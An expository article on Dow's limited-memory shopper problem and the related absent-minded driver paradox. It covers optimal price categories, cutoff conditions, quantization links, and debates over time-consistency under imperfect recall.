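# Dow's limited-memory search problem: comparing prices when only a rough impression can be remembered

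## The shopper's problem

In Dow's limited-memory search problem, a shopper compares the price of the same good at two stores but, at the second store, can remember only a rough impression of the first price, such as "high" or "low". The economist James Dow posed the problem in *Search Decisions with Limited Memory* (1991) and worked out which impressions would serve such a shopper best. The problem belongs to the study of bounded rationality, the part of economics that deals with people whose memory, attention or ability to calculate is limited.

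In the simplest version, the shopper has to buy one unit of a good from one of two stores. They check the price at one store, then at the other, and then buy from either one. With an exact memory, they could compare the two prices and pay the lower one, but at the second store they remember only whether the first price was "high" or "low".

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein gives a full statement of the set-up in a textbook chapter based on Dow's paper. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, divides the shopping trip into four stages:

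1. The shopper sees the first price.
2. The shopper files it in a category, and from then on keeps only the name of the category and the knowledge of which prices it covers.
3. The shopper sees the second price exactly.
4. The shopper buys at the second store if the price there is below the average of the first prices that belong to the remembered category, and otherwise goes back to the first store.

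Suppose the first price is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40, and the shopper remembers 10 and 20 only as "low" and 30 and 40 only as "high". The expected first price is then 15 for a shopper who remembers "low" and 35 for one who remembers "high". If the second price is 18, the shopper who remembers "high" buys immediately, while the one who remembers "low" goes back to the first store because 15 is less than 18. Going back saves 8 if the first price was 10, but the shopper pays 2 more than necessary if it was 20. If the second price is 12, the shopper who remembers "low" can make the opposite mistake, buying immediately and paying 2 more than necessary if the first price was 10.

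The shopper compares the second price with the average price in the remembered category because she wants to minimize her expected payment and knows nothing else about the first price. Going back costs the category's average in expectation, while staying costs the second price for certain. Her expected payment is therefore the smaller of the two, and one way of sorting prices into categories is better than another if it makes this payment lower on average across all possible pairs of prices at the two stores.

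### What the shopper knows and can do

Before setting out, the shopper in Dow's problem chooses a partition, which divides all possible first prices into categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The only restriction is on the number of categories. Rubinstein uses two, only for simplicity. One bit of memory can distinguish at most two categories because a bit takes one of two values.

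The shopper can group prices in any way, such as filing 10 and 40 under one name and 20 and 30 under another, or keeping a category for prime numbers. Rubinstein asks why people nevertheless call a store expensive or cheap, and never call its price "extreme" or prime. He places the question in a more ambitious programme to explain everyday classifications by their usefulness, including why people divide furniture into chairs and tables rather than "chables" and "tairs", each containing some of both. Dow's problem is a small case in which one can prove something of the kind, because the best two categories are the prices above a cutoff and the prices below it.

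The shopper also knows how likely each price is at each store. These probabilities can differ between the two stores, but the prices must be independent. Otherwise, the rule in stage 4 would need correcting. If both stores tended to have low prices on the same days, a low second price would make it more likely that the forgotten first price was also low, and the shopper would have to revise the category's average before comparing. The sellers draw their prices from fixed distributions and don't respond to the shopper's memory.

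Going back to the first store is free, and the old price still holds there. Rubinstein also requires at least one possible second price to lie strictly between two possible first prices, which ensures that memory is useful. If the second store always charged more than 40 in the example above, the shopper would always go back and would not need to remember anything about the first price.

The shopper's memory is fixed, so effort cannot add a third category. Rubinstein explicitly leaves aside the trade-off between finer information and its cost. The model also places no limit on the thinking that goes into choosing the partition, which is a strange assumption about someone who cannot remember a price. The shopper can calculate the expected spending for every possible way of sorting prices and pick the best.

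### A loose use of the word "search"

Dow describes the decision maker as "searching to find a low price", but in most of economics "search" suggests a different problem, where the main decision is when to stop. Neugebauer, Di Cagno and colleagues (2014) ran a laboratory experiment on this more common problem in *Recall Searching with and without Recall*. Their subjects received offers one at a time, paid for each, and kept the accepted offer minus the total cost of the offers. The best plan for a subject who cares only about average earnings is to fix a reservation value in advance and accept the first offer above it. At that value, the expected improvement from one more offer equals its cost. In one round the offers followed a normal distribution with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 250, each cost 100, and the reservation value was 599.5.

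Dow's shopper does not decide when to stop searching. The second visit costs nothing and is compulsory. As Rubinstein points out, the shopper cannot stop at the first store even after finding the lowest possible price. Chen, Iyer and Pazgal (2008), who put shoppers of this type into a market with competing firms in *Price Categorization, Limited Memory, and Competition*, also warn against reading the process as a search across firms. The compulsory visit makes it easier to tell how much remembering the first price is worth, because if the shopper could stop early, part of the benefit of a good first price would come from saving a trip.

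Search theorists say that a person has "recall" if earlier offers remain open. Neugebauer and colleagues note that "no recall" in this literature usually means that past options are gone, as when a house seller turns down a bid and the bidder leaves, and has nothing to do with poor memory. Dow's shopper can remember the first store's price only roughly, but has recall in the search theorist's sense because the store will still sell at that price.

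### Why anyone would forget a price

One objection to the model is that a shopper who cannot remember a price between two shops could write it down. The usual reply is that a price is often more than one number. Rubinstein mentions service fees, payment arrangements and the length of the warranty. His earlier working paper, *On Price Recognition and Computational Complexity in a Monopolistic Model* (1991), gives the example of a stereo set, for which the buyer gets a list of component prices, tax and various fees. Chen and colleagues address the objection directly and give much the same reply. They argue that the buyer needs to compare overall impressions that take in discounts, trade-in payments, financing, delivery and assembly charges, and that writing down the posted price would not preserve such an impression. They think the model fits complicated purchases best.

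This is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with stage 3. If offers are so hard to reduce to a figure, it is unclear how the shopper can grasp the second one exactly. One possible answer is that the shopper can still look at the second offer, while the first has faded from memory. Chen and colleagues also examine a variant in which the shopper knows only the category of each price and compares the categories, which removes the asymmetry.

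Rubinstein gives two other uses of the same mathematics in which nobody forgets anything. In one, the "shopper" is a team of two people. The first sees the price at the first store and sends a message to the second, who sees the other price and decides where to buy. The message can be only one of two words, and the team has to agree beforehand which prices each word will cover. This is perhaps the most natural version of the problem, because organisations do work with short codes and standard forms, and because it is easy to see why the second person never knew the exact first price.

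In the other reading, which Rubinstein credits to Kathy Graddy, a buyer needs one unit of a good and can buy it today or tomorrow. The buyer sees today's price exactly, but can ask only one question about tomorrow's, of the form "Will it be in this set?", and gets a true answer. Today's price therefore corresponds to the second price, and tomorrow's to the first, since the buyer learns only its category. The match is exact only if the buyer chooses the question before seeing today's price. A buyer who saw today's price first could ask whether tomorrow's will be lower and choose correctly every time.

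### Information sets and imperfect recall

Decision theorists have a standard way to represent what a person knows when acting. They draw every course that events might take, then group the situations that the person cannot tell apart at that moment. Each group is called an information set. In the numerical example, "I remember low and the price here is 18" is one information set containing two situations, one where the first store charged 10 and one where it charged 20. Because the shopper cannot distinguish them, any plan must assign the same action to both.

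A person has perfect recall if, at every choice, they still have all the information they had before and remember everything they did. Rubinstein states the condition in terms of experience, meaning the list of information sets a person has passed through and the actions they took at each. With perfect recall, any two situations in the same information set follow from the same experience. Dow's shopper has imperfect recall because they could tell a first price of 10 from one of 20 when filing it but can't at the second store, even though the two prices gave them different experiences. This is a fairly mild form of imperfect recall, since the shopper always knows which store they are in, unlike the absent-minded driver of a later and more famous puzzle, who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

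Most economic theory implicitly assumes perfect recall. Rubinstein remarks that when models do restrict what people can remember, it is usually because the model would otherwise be too hard to solve, and seldom because the restriction is a plausible account of memory. Dow's problem, by contrast, is about forgetting itself.

### What came before, and what Dow added

Herbert Simon started the study of bounded rationality with his papers of the 1950s, which argued that economists should take mental limits seriously. As Conlisk (1996) summarises in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Simon proposed that people make a limited search and accept the first option that is good enough, rather than examining every option and picking the best. He called this "satisficing".

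A second line of work came from the theory of repeated games, in which the same players meet again and again. Some theorists modelled a player as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves from state to state according to what the other player has just done. A machine with few states has to treat many different pasts as the same, so it too sorts the past into categories. Lipman's (1995) survey of the field, *Information Processing and Bounded Rationality*, therefore lists automata among the "partitional" models.

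Chen and colleagues write that in most earlier models the modeller set the categories, whereas Dow let the decision maker choose them. This slightly overstates the contrast, because players do choose their machines in some work on repeated games. But Dow isolated the choice of categories in a problem with one person and one purchase, where one can see exactly what makes one category better than another. Dow then considered a shopper with several purchases to make, and found a case in which a single bit of memory helps more when the shopper devotes it entirely to one of two purchases than when it carries joint information about both.

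The fourteen-page paper appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in January 1991. Dow was then at London Business School and had earned a doctorate at Princeton in 1987 with a thesis called "Three Essays on Search and Information", according to his curriculum vitae in London Business School's *James Dow* (2024).

### Forgetful, yet a perfect planner

Dow's shopper only partly resembles Simon's boundedly rational agent. The shopper's memory is severely limited, but the shopper uses it optimally. Unable to remember an exact price between one store and the next, the shopper still compares every possible partition of prices, chooses the best one, and remembers at the second store exactly which prices "low" covers. Conlisk's main complaint about standard economics is that it ignores the effort of deliberation, and Dow's model ignores it too.

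Rubinstein concedes the tension, which he finds in many models of bounded rationality, but defends the combination for routine decisions. In these, a person applies some rule day after day with little thought, and once in a while considers whether it is a good rule, given what they are able to carry out. The same person can then be fully rational when evaluating the rule and limited in ability when applying it. Chen and colleagues add, from psychology, that a rule for sorting prices could sit in long-term memory, built up over years of shopping and perhaps without conscious calculation, while the price seen ten minutes ago depends on short-term memory, which holds much less. On this view, the shopper never solves the optimisation problem, but experience brings them somewhere near the solution.

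These replies work well for someone who buys the same groceries every week. They work less well for a car or a kitchen, which people buy too rarely to learn much about what "high" should mean. Yet those are the purchases with the financing terms, trade-ins and delivery charges that made it plausible for the shopper to forget the price. The model needs a shopper who forgets prices but plans well, and good planning is least plausible for the purchases where forgetting is most plausible. This is less of a problem for the two-person team, since a firm can spend weeks designing a code that its buyers then use in seconds.

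## How to use a small memory well

To prove that a cutoff separates the best two categories, Rubinstein uses a short argument about moving one price from one category to the other. The argument also shows where the cutoff must lie.

### Why the categories are "low" and "high"

Let EL and EH be the average first prices in the "low" and "high" categories. The shopper compares the second price with the average for the category they remember. If the second price is below both averages, they buy at the second store whichever category they remember, and if it is above both, they go back to the first. Memory affects the purchase only when the second price falls between EL and EH. In that case, a shopper who remembers "low" goes back and pays the first price, while one who remembers "high" pays the second.

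According to the theorem, the best partition divides first prices at λ, the average of the second prices that fall between EL and EH. First prices below λ go in "low" and those above λ go in "high".

To see why, suppose the shopper files some first price x as "high" although x is less than λ. If the shopper instead files x as "low" but still uses the old averages at the second store, the outcome changes only when the first price is x and the second price falls between those averages. The shopper then pays x instead of the second price, which is λ on average, so the expected payment falls. Switching to the correct averages for the new categories can only reduce it further, so the original partition was not the best. The same argument in reverse rules out filing a price above λ as "low".

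The argument fails if no second price can fall between EL and EH, but then memory never affects the purchase, and the partition cannot be the best. The set-up guarantees a second price strictly between two possible first prices, so the shopper could do better by giving one of those first prices its own category.

For example, suppose again that the first price is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30 or 40, and that the second is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50. If a shopper remembers 10 and 30 as "low" and 20 and 40 as "high", the category averages are 20 and 30, and the shopper pays 18.50 on average. The two categories lead to different choices only when the second price is between 20 and 30. Those second prices average 25, which is more than 20, so a first price of 20 should be in "low". Moving it there saves 5 on average on one trip in twenty, which lowers the expected payment to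 18.25. The "high" category now contains only 40, and using 40 as its average lowers the expected payment to 18.

If the shopper instead files 10 and 40 as "extreme" and 20 and 30 as "middling", both categories average 25. The shopper then behaves the same way after either label and pays 18.75, the same as with no memory. This partly answers Rubinstein's question of why nobody describes a store's prices as extreme.

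Rubinstein calls the extension to more than two categories simple, and *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2023) works it out for a wider class of problems. Its proof uses straight lines, which also give another explanation of why categories never have gaps. Once the shopper has filed the first price under a name, the rule at the second store is fixed, so the expected payment is a straight line in the actual first price x, with a slope equal to the chance of going back. With 10 and 20 as "low" and 30 and 40 as "high", the shopper pays 2.25 + 0.7x on average after filing x as "low", and 12.25 + 0.3x after filing it as "high". The lines cross at 25, so "low" gives the lower average payment for prices below 25 and "high" for prices above it. With more names there are more lines, but each is the lowest over a single unbroken stretch of prices.

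Lyu and colleagues call their general condition "dual expectations". Each category's average is calculated from the probabilities of first prices. Each cutoff is the average of the second prices that fall between the averages of the two neighbouring categories. When the first price is at a cutoff, the shopper is indifferent between the two category names.

### A test that bad partitions can pass

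The cutoff in the theorem depends on EL and EH, which in turn depend on the cutoff, so the theorem does not give the cutoff directly. The best partition must satisfy this consistency condition, but other partitions may satisfy it too.

The example above stopped at such a partition. With 10, 20 and 30 as "low" and 40 as "high", the category averages are 20 and 40, and the second prices that lie between those averages have a mean of 30. A first price of 30 is exactly at this cutoff, so it can be in either category under the condition, and no price is on the wrong side. Yet moving 30 to "high" lowers the expected payment from 18 to 17.75, the best that two categories can achieve here.

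The same problem can occur without a tie. If a first price of 10 is slightly less likely than the other three, the average of "low" rises above 20 and the cutoff rises above 30. The partition then satisfies the condition with no price at the cutoff, but it still costs more than putting 30 in "high". The test checks the effect of moving a price while the averages stay fixed, so it can miss a gain that appears only after the averages adjust.

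Other models of limited memory also produce conditions that an optimal strategy must satisfy but that don't give a formula for it. In *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints*, Jehiel and Steiner (2019) study an agent who draws signals repeatedly but remembers only the last. They show that at the optimum the agent is indifferent between acting on that signal and starting again.

For many common price distributions, though, only one set of cutoffs satisfies the condition. Lyu and colleagues prove this for cases where the probability densities of both prices are logconcave, which means the logarithm of the density never bends upwards. Uniform and normal distributions are logconcave, but a distribution with two separate peaks, such as one for a store that alternates between a sale price and a regular price, is not.

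Even when several partitions pass the test, the theorem greatly reduces the work of finding the best one. There are 524,287 ways to divide twenty possible prices into two categories, but only 19 of them use a cutoff. The problem can be much harder when the things to be remembered have no natural order like that of prices. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, considers an agent that must sort arbitrary situations into a limited number of memory states and later choose an action. Deciding whether a given number of states can keep the loss below a given bound is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case.

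### What one bit is worth

Suppose both prices are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the shopper remembers only the first price's category, which has average m. With probability 1 − m, the second price is above m, so the shopper goes back and pays m on average. Otherwise, the shopper buys at the second store and pays m/2 on average. The expected payment is m(1 − m) + m²/2, or m − m²/2.

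A shopper with no memory always uses m = 0.5 and pays 0.375 on average, while a shopper with exact memory pays 1/3. With one bit of memory, the best cutoff is 0.5 by symmetry, which gives category averages of 0.25 and 0.75 and an average payment of 0.34375. One bit therefore eliminates 75% of the extra average payment that results from having no memory.

Remembering the first price saves the shopper fairly little. A shopper who visited only one store would pay 0.5 on average. Visiting a second store while remembering nothing about the first saves 0.125, because the shopper can still buy at the second store if the price there is low and go back to the first if it is high. Exact memory saves only about 0.042 more.

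Adding categories helps, but the returns diminish quickly. Lyu and colleagues show that when both distributions are uniform, the best k categories have equal widths. These categories recover a share 1 − 1/k² of the loss, so three recover 89% and four, which need two bits, recover 94%. The second bit adds about 19 percentage points, a quarter as much as the first.

These results are closely related to quantization, the engineering problem of representing a continuous quantity by a few levels, as when a device rounds a sound signal before storing it. Engineers usually choose the levels to minimise the average squared difference between the true value and its rounded version. When the second price is uniformly distributed, the shopper's remaining loss is exactly half of that average squared difference, with the category averages as the levels, so the same categories minimise both.

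The two problems differ when some second prices are more likely than others. Remembering 0.4 as 0.5 makes the shopper pay more only if the second price falls between 0.4 and 0.5. The shopper therefore benefits from fine distinctions both among common first prices and among first prices close to common second prices. Lyu and colleagues note that quantization theory had developed the first idea, while the second had received less attention.

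They also show that if both densities are logconcave, one category is narrowest and the others get wider with distance from it in either direction. When one density is uniform and the other has a single peak, the narrowest category contains that peak or is next to the category that does. If first prices cluster around 0.7 and second prices around 0.3, the shopper will usually make the finest distinctions somewhere between the two. Lyu and colleagues see the same pattern of widths in many energy-efficiency ratings for homes and cars.

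### When the second store is cheaper

If the first price stays uniform but the second has density 2(1 − y), so that low prices y are more likely and the average is 1/3, the best cutoff falls from 0.5 to 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.423. It falls because most second prices between the two category averages are now close to the lower one. A first price of 0.45 was slightly better than average before, but the shopper now has a good chance of finding a lower price at the second store and should remember 0.45 as "high". Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that, for logconcave densities, every cutoff moves down if the ratio of the new second-price density to the old one falls steadily as the price rises.

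One can find the new cutoff by starting with a guess and correcting it repeatedly. A cutoff of 0.5 gives category averages of 0.25 and 0.75, and the second prices that fall between those two values have an average of 0.458. Repeating the calculation with 0.458 as the cutoff gives 0.439, then 0.430, and the sequence settles at about 0.423. Lloyd's algorithm, a classic method in quantization, alternates between averages and cutoffs in the same way. Because both densities are logconcave, the procedure can't settle on a suboptimal cutoff here, as it could if the calculation left several different cutoffs unchanged.

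Moving the cutoff makes little difference. The shopper pays 0.2604 on average with the old cutoff of 0.5 and 0.2596 with the correct one. The old cutoff recovers 75% of the loss from forgetting, and the correct one recovers 77%. The model's assumption of a perfect planner is therefore less troubling, because a shopper with a roughly sensible idea of "high" gets nearly all the benefit, at least with smooth distributions like these.

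### One bit for two purchases

In a case that Dow found, a shopper with two purchases to make and a single bit of memory does better to use the bit for only one purchase than to store some information about both.

In a simple example, a shopper needs two goods, A and B, and two stores sell both. The shopper sees both prices at the first store, remembers one bit of information about them, sees both prices at the second store, and then buys each good wherever they expect it to be cheaper. All four prices are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

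| What the bit records | Expected total payment | Saving from the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0 |
| Whether A's first price is above 0.5 | 0.71875 | 0.03125 |
| Whether the two first prices add up to more than 1 | 0.7222 | 0.0278 |
| Whether both first prices are below 0.618 | 0.7275 | 0.0225 |

The cutoff of 0.618 in the last row is the best one for that kind of bit, but that bit still saves less than three quarters as much as the bit about A alone.

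The saving depends on how far the bit moves the average remembered prices from 0.5, where they would be without it. With uniform second prices, the saving on each good is half the average squared distance. The bit about A moves A's average up or down by 0.25 and leaves B's unchanged. The bit about the sum moves both averages, but only by 1/6 each, because a high total may be due mostly to the other good. The bit about A saves more because the square of 0.25 is 0.0625, while two squares of 1/6 add up to 0.056, even though the bit about the sum moves the averages by more in total (1/3 compared with 0.25).

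No other joint bit does better in this example. Roychowdhury (2016), in *Optimal quantizers for some absolutely continuous probability measures*, studies how to represent every point of a square by one of a few chosen points with the smallest average squared distance. For two points, the best division cuts the square in half parallel to a side, with an error of 5/48, while cutting along a diagonal gives 1/9. If the sides of the square represent the first prices of A and B, the parallel cut corresponds to a bit about one price, and the diagonal cut to a bit about the sum of the prices or about which is higher. Adding half of each error to 2/3, the total payment with exact memory, gives the 0.71875 and 0.7222 in the table.

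However, a bit about one good is not always the best use of a single bit. Suppose that each good's first price is 0.5 with probability 0.8, and 0 or 1 with probability 0.1 each, while second prices remain uniform. The best bit about one good separates one of the rare prices from the other two, for example 0 from 0.5 and 1. It lowers the expected total payment from 0.75 to 0.73611. A bit that records whether at least one first price was 1 and neither was 0 lowers it to 0.73565.

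The joint bit is slightly better here, because a bit about one good carries so little information. The single-good bit gives the same answer on nine trips out of ten, and A's average then moves only from 0.5 to 0.556. On the remaining trips, the average drops to 0. Because the joint bit pools the rare events of two goods, it gives its rarer answer more often, on 17% of trips, and both averages then rise to about 0.765. The squared movements, averaged over all trips and added across the goods, come to 0.0287 for the joint bit and 0.0278 for the single-good bit.

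The advantage of specialising can also disappear with a slightly larger memory. With uniform prices and three categories instead of two, using all three for A gives a total payment of about 0.713. Roychowdhury finds a three-way division of the square with an error of 0.0662, or a payment of about 0.700. One category covers most of the trips on which B was expensive, and the other two divide the remaining trips by whether A was cheap or expensive. With four categories, his best division cuts the square into four equal smaller squares. This uses one bit for each good and gives a payment of 0.6875.

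All these examples assume that the first store's prices for A and B are unrelated. In practice, a store that charges a lot for one thing often charges a lot for others, and then a single impression can help with both purchases. In the extreme case where the two first prices are always equal, one bit with a cutoff at 0.5 works as well for each good as it did for a single good. The total payment is then 0.6875, the same as the lowest total that two bits can achieve when the prices are independent.

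## What kind of forgetting this is: the shopper and the absent-minded driver

Whether Dow's shopper has imperfect recall in the formal sense depends on whether assigning the first price to a category counts as a decision. If she chooses the categories before the trip and then assigns the price automatically, her only decision on the trip comes at the second store. The formal definition compares only what a person knew at the moments when they had to act, so in this case she has perfect recall.

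Rubinstein discusses forgetful decision makers in a chapter on limited memory but puts the shopper in the next chapter, "Choosing What to Know", where poor memory is just one possible reason for a limit on partitions.

Suppose instead that the shopper looks at the first price and then decides how to label it. By the second store she has forgotten something she knew when she chose the label, so her recall is imperfect. The best plan and the expected payment are the same either way. The distinction matters when we ask whether she would keep to her plan at the first store, because she has a choice there only if labeling the price is a decision.

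*Conditional Recall* (2025) summarises a 1999 result by Ritzberger that perfect recall combines three independent properties: a person never forgets what they did, never forgets what they knew, and can always tell past, present and future apart. The shopper lacks only the second property. She has forgotten something she knew, but she remembers what she did, since she still has the label she chose, and she knows which store she is in.

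### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, introduced a driver who cannot remember whether he has already passed a highway exit. He plans his trip home in a bar late at night. To get home he has to take the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both exits he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. Because the exits also look the same to him, they belong to one information set, and he has to follow the same rule at each. Passing through an information set twice in this way is called absent-mindedness.

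If the driver cannot randomise, he should always continue, which takes him to the motel. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p². The best p is 2/3, which gives 4/3.

When the driver reaches an exit, he wants to change his plan, even though his preferences are the same and he always knew he would reach one. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so over many trips 60% of his arrivals are at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein take this share as his belief that he is at the first exit. He then reviews his plan, assuming that he will use any new probability p at the next exit too. His expected payoff is still 4p(1 − p) + p² if he is at the first exit, but it is 4(1 − p) + p if he is at the second. Weighting these by 0.6 and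 0.4 gives a best p of 1/3, with an expected payoff of 1.8 compared with 1.6 for the original plan.

Giving in would be a mistake, because a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit averages only 1 per trip. His original plan is ex ante optimal, meaning that it is the best plan judged before the trip starts. But it is not time-consistent, because at an exit he would want to revise it if he could also change later steps. The only time-consistent plan is to continue with probability 4/9. A driver with that plan believes he is at the first exit with probability 9/13, and 4/9 is the best choice given that belief. This plan averages about 1.19 per trip, less than the 4/3 he would average with the original plan.

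Nothing in the published texts suggests that the driver problem came from the shopper's problem. Piccione and Rubinstein do not cite Dow in this paper or in their later reply to critics. They also set aside the ways people can affect what they remember, which is the subject of Dow's paper.

### Why a coin helps only the driver

To get home, the driver has to pass the first exit and take the second, which no fixed rule can achieve. Tossing a coin sometimes gets him home, but only if he tosses it separately at each exit. A single toss in the bar would only choose between always exiting and always continuing.

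The shopper gains nothing by randomising. Isbell proved in 1957 that randomising cannot improve on the best fixed plan unless a person can pass through the same information set twice. Piccione and Rubinstein's version of the proof considers one information set at a time, with every other decision held fixed. The expected payoff is then a weighted average of the payoffs from the available actions, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The person can therefore replace randomising with the best action there, then do the same at every other information set. The argument fails for the driver because changing the probability at one exit also changes it at the other, which produces the p².

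In the earlier example, with both prices uniform between 0 and 1 and a cutoff of 0.5, a shopper who finds a first price of 0.4 pays 0.33125 on average if she files it as "low" and 0.38125 if she files it as "high". If she tossed a coin to choose the label, her average would fall between those two figures. The same is true of tossing a coin at the second store, where she chooses between a known price and the average of the remembered category.

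*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026), on the value of extra information, excludes absent-mindedness throughout, so there too a plan without randomisation can always do as well as any other. Rubinstein also points out that a team cannot be absent-minded if each member acts only once. Two people can therefore act out the shopper's problem, one at each store, but not the driver's.

### Would the shopper keep to her plan?

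Although the shopper is not absent-minded, her best plan is not time-consistent either. Suppose again that she sees 0.4 and will remember it only as "low". Her plan is to buy at the second store only if the price there is below 0.25, the average of the "low" category. While she still knows that the first price is 0.4, this threshold seems too low, since she would rather pay 0.3 than 0.4. She would pay 0.33125 on average by following the plan, but 0.32 with a threshold of 0.4.

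Averaged over all first prices, such revisions would save about 0.0104, which is the difference between the average price paid with one bit of memory and with an exact memory. To carry out every revision, the shopper would have to know at the second store whether "low" meant 0.4 or 0.1 on this trip, which amounts to remembering the price itself.

Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, raises the same difficulty about a different problem. In the main part of his example, a person sees a random event, "left" or "right", and can stop with a payoff of 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets what she saw and has to guess it. A correct guess pays 5 after "left" and 6 after "right", and a wrong guess pays nothing. The best plan is to stop after "left", go on after "right", and guess "right". Under the usual definition, this plan is not time-consistent, because after seeing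 "left" she would rather go on and guess "left". Battigalli asks how she could do this, since when the time comes to guess, she will notice nothing unusual, assume that she followed the plan, and guess "right".

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) argue that people can sometimes pass on an order even when they cannot pass on the information behind it. An officer who sees the battlefield may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them whether to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a long report but remember the decision they based on it.

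This is a fair point about memory in general, but it doesn't make the shopper's revision work. She can arrive at the second store with only one of two possible memories, whatever they mean. She could replace "low" and "high" with two orders, "buy below 0.25" and "buy below 0.75", and nothing would change. To adjust the order to each first price, she would need more than two orders.

### One decision at a time

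Under a weaker test, the person may change only one decision while the others stay as planned. If no such change would improve on the plan, the plan is multiselves-consistent. The name comes from treating a person as several selves who share a goal but decide separately, an approach Rubinstein traces to Strotz's 1956 work on people whose preferences change over time.

The shopper's best plan passes this test. With the later thresholds fixed at 0.25 and 0.75, she pays less on average by labeling first prices below 0.5 "low" and those above it "high", as the plan does. Each threshold she uses at the second store is the average first price in its category, so she cannot gain by changing it either. The cutoff theorem's condition amounts to the same test, and some inferior partitions also satisfy it.

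Even a useless plan can pass this test. Suppose the shopper files first prices between 0.25 and 0.75 as "middling" and all others as "extreme". As in the earlier example, both categories have the same average, so the label makes no difference at the second store. She therefore has no reason to file any price differently or to change her threshold of 0.5.

Rubinstein's password example has the same structure. A person chooses a password, L or R, and later has to repeat it without remembering the choice. Repeating L correctly pays 1, repeating R correctly pays 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. Choosing L twice is multiselves-consistent, because changing either choice alone produces a mismatch. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses a similar example to show that a multiselves-consistent plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, since the inferior plan remains consistent however much the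 better payoff is raised. The shopper's possible loss is smaller, because she cannot do worse than with no labels as long as she makes the best use of her labels at the second store.

Battigalli proposes a test of intermediate strength, in which a person may change the current decision and also later decisions in situations that the original plan would never have produced. Suppose the shopper plans to file every first price as "low" and always use a threshold of 0.5. If the first price is 0.9, she can file it as "high" instead. When she later finds a label she was never supposed to use, she can infer that she changed the plan and raise the threshold to, say, 0.75, which lowers her expected payment from 0.575 to about 0.506. The useless plan of filing every price as "low" therefore fails the test. The plan with "middling" and "extreme" passes because it already uses both labels, so she could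 not infer a change from either one.

### Can the driver control the next exit?

The multiselves approach can also resolve the driver's difficulty. Suppose that at an exit he assumes he will continue with probability 2/3 at any other exit. He believes with probability 0.6 that he is at the first exit, so leaving the highway is worth 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second, which also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that an ex ante optimal plan always passes this version of the test, which treats even two visits to the same information set as separate decisions.

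Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that this is the correct analysis and that the example contains no paradox. They hold that the driver can decide only what to do at his current exit. He knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other exit, but he cannot coordinate the two decisions once he has left the bar. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) adopts this reading for a negotiator who loses track of the rounds, on the grounds that an absent-minded person who deviated from a plan would forget doing so.

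Piccione and Rubinstein accept this as one possible assumption but deny that rationality requires it. People normally regard their future choices as their own, and a theory that drops this idea cannot explain why someone should prefer R twice to L twice in the password example. They also ask why the driver should think of his change of mind as a single event, when he will face identical circumstances at the next exit.

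To make the disagreement concrete, they imagine that the driver runs a program at each exit to calculate the rational probability of continuing. He can accept the result or replace the program with one that uses a different fixed probability from then on. If the output is 2/3 and the replacement would use 1/3, the calculation at the exit favours replacing the program, even though it seems that a rational driver should always accept a rational program's output. In this case, he does control what happens at the next exit.

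Both sides recommend the same plan and disagree only about what reasoning at an exit could support it. Piccione and Rubinstein call it obvious that the driver should commit to the ex ante optimum. In an online post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just recalculate the original plan at each exit and follow it. Wei Dai also notes, as a weakness of Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, that no plan passes it if the driver cannot randomise. A driver who plans to continue believes he is equally likely to be at either exit and would rather leave, while one who plans to leave knows he is at the first exit and would rather continue.

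Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, blames the belief of 0.6 instead. The driver knew he would reach an exit, so arriving at one should not change his probability of 2/3 that he drives past the first exit on this trip. If he divides that 2/3 equally between the two exits and adds the remaining 1/3 to the first, his probability of being at the first exit is 2/3. Schwarz shows that the calculation at the exit then agrees with the one in the bar, provided the driver assumes he will choose the same probability at both exits.

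Piccione and Rubinstein had already considered this rule and found that following it can lose money. Suppose a trip is equally likely to have one stop or two, and the traveller cannot tell the stops apart. At every stop, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if the trip has one stop and costs $1 if it has two. Under Schwarz's rule, the traveller considers the two kinds of trip equally likely and accepts each time. He wins $1.10 on half his trips and loses $2 on the other half.

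None of this affects the shopper's beliefs, because she reaches each information set at most once per trip, and the two rules then give the same probabilities. The multiselves reading also suits her better than it suits the driver, because her inability to adjust the later threshold follows directly from the limit on her memory, whereas whether the driver can control the next exit is an extra assumption. Piccione and Rubinstein's objection still applies to the useless plan, though, because a shopper who chooses her labels and thresholds together before setting out would never choose it.

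### Remembering the plan

Rubinstein warns that the standard model leaves open whether a person remembers their plan, or remembers having changed it. In the password example, someone who remembers that the plan was to choose R both times can infer the forgotten password from that alone. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that if a person is not absent-minded and never loses information about chance events, the ex ante optimal plans are exactly the time-consistent ones. This result does not cover the shopper, because the first price is a chance event and she cannot infer it from any plan.

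The shopper still needs her plan to know what her label means. The driver could forget his plan and work it out again at the exit, because only one probability is best. The shopper could not always do this, because labeling the cheaper half of prices "A" and the rest "B" works exactly as well as the reverse. If she arrives at the second store remembering only "A", she cannot calculate which half it covers. If the label is "low", she can tell from the word's ordinary meaning.

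## Sellers, longer memories and experiments

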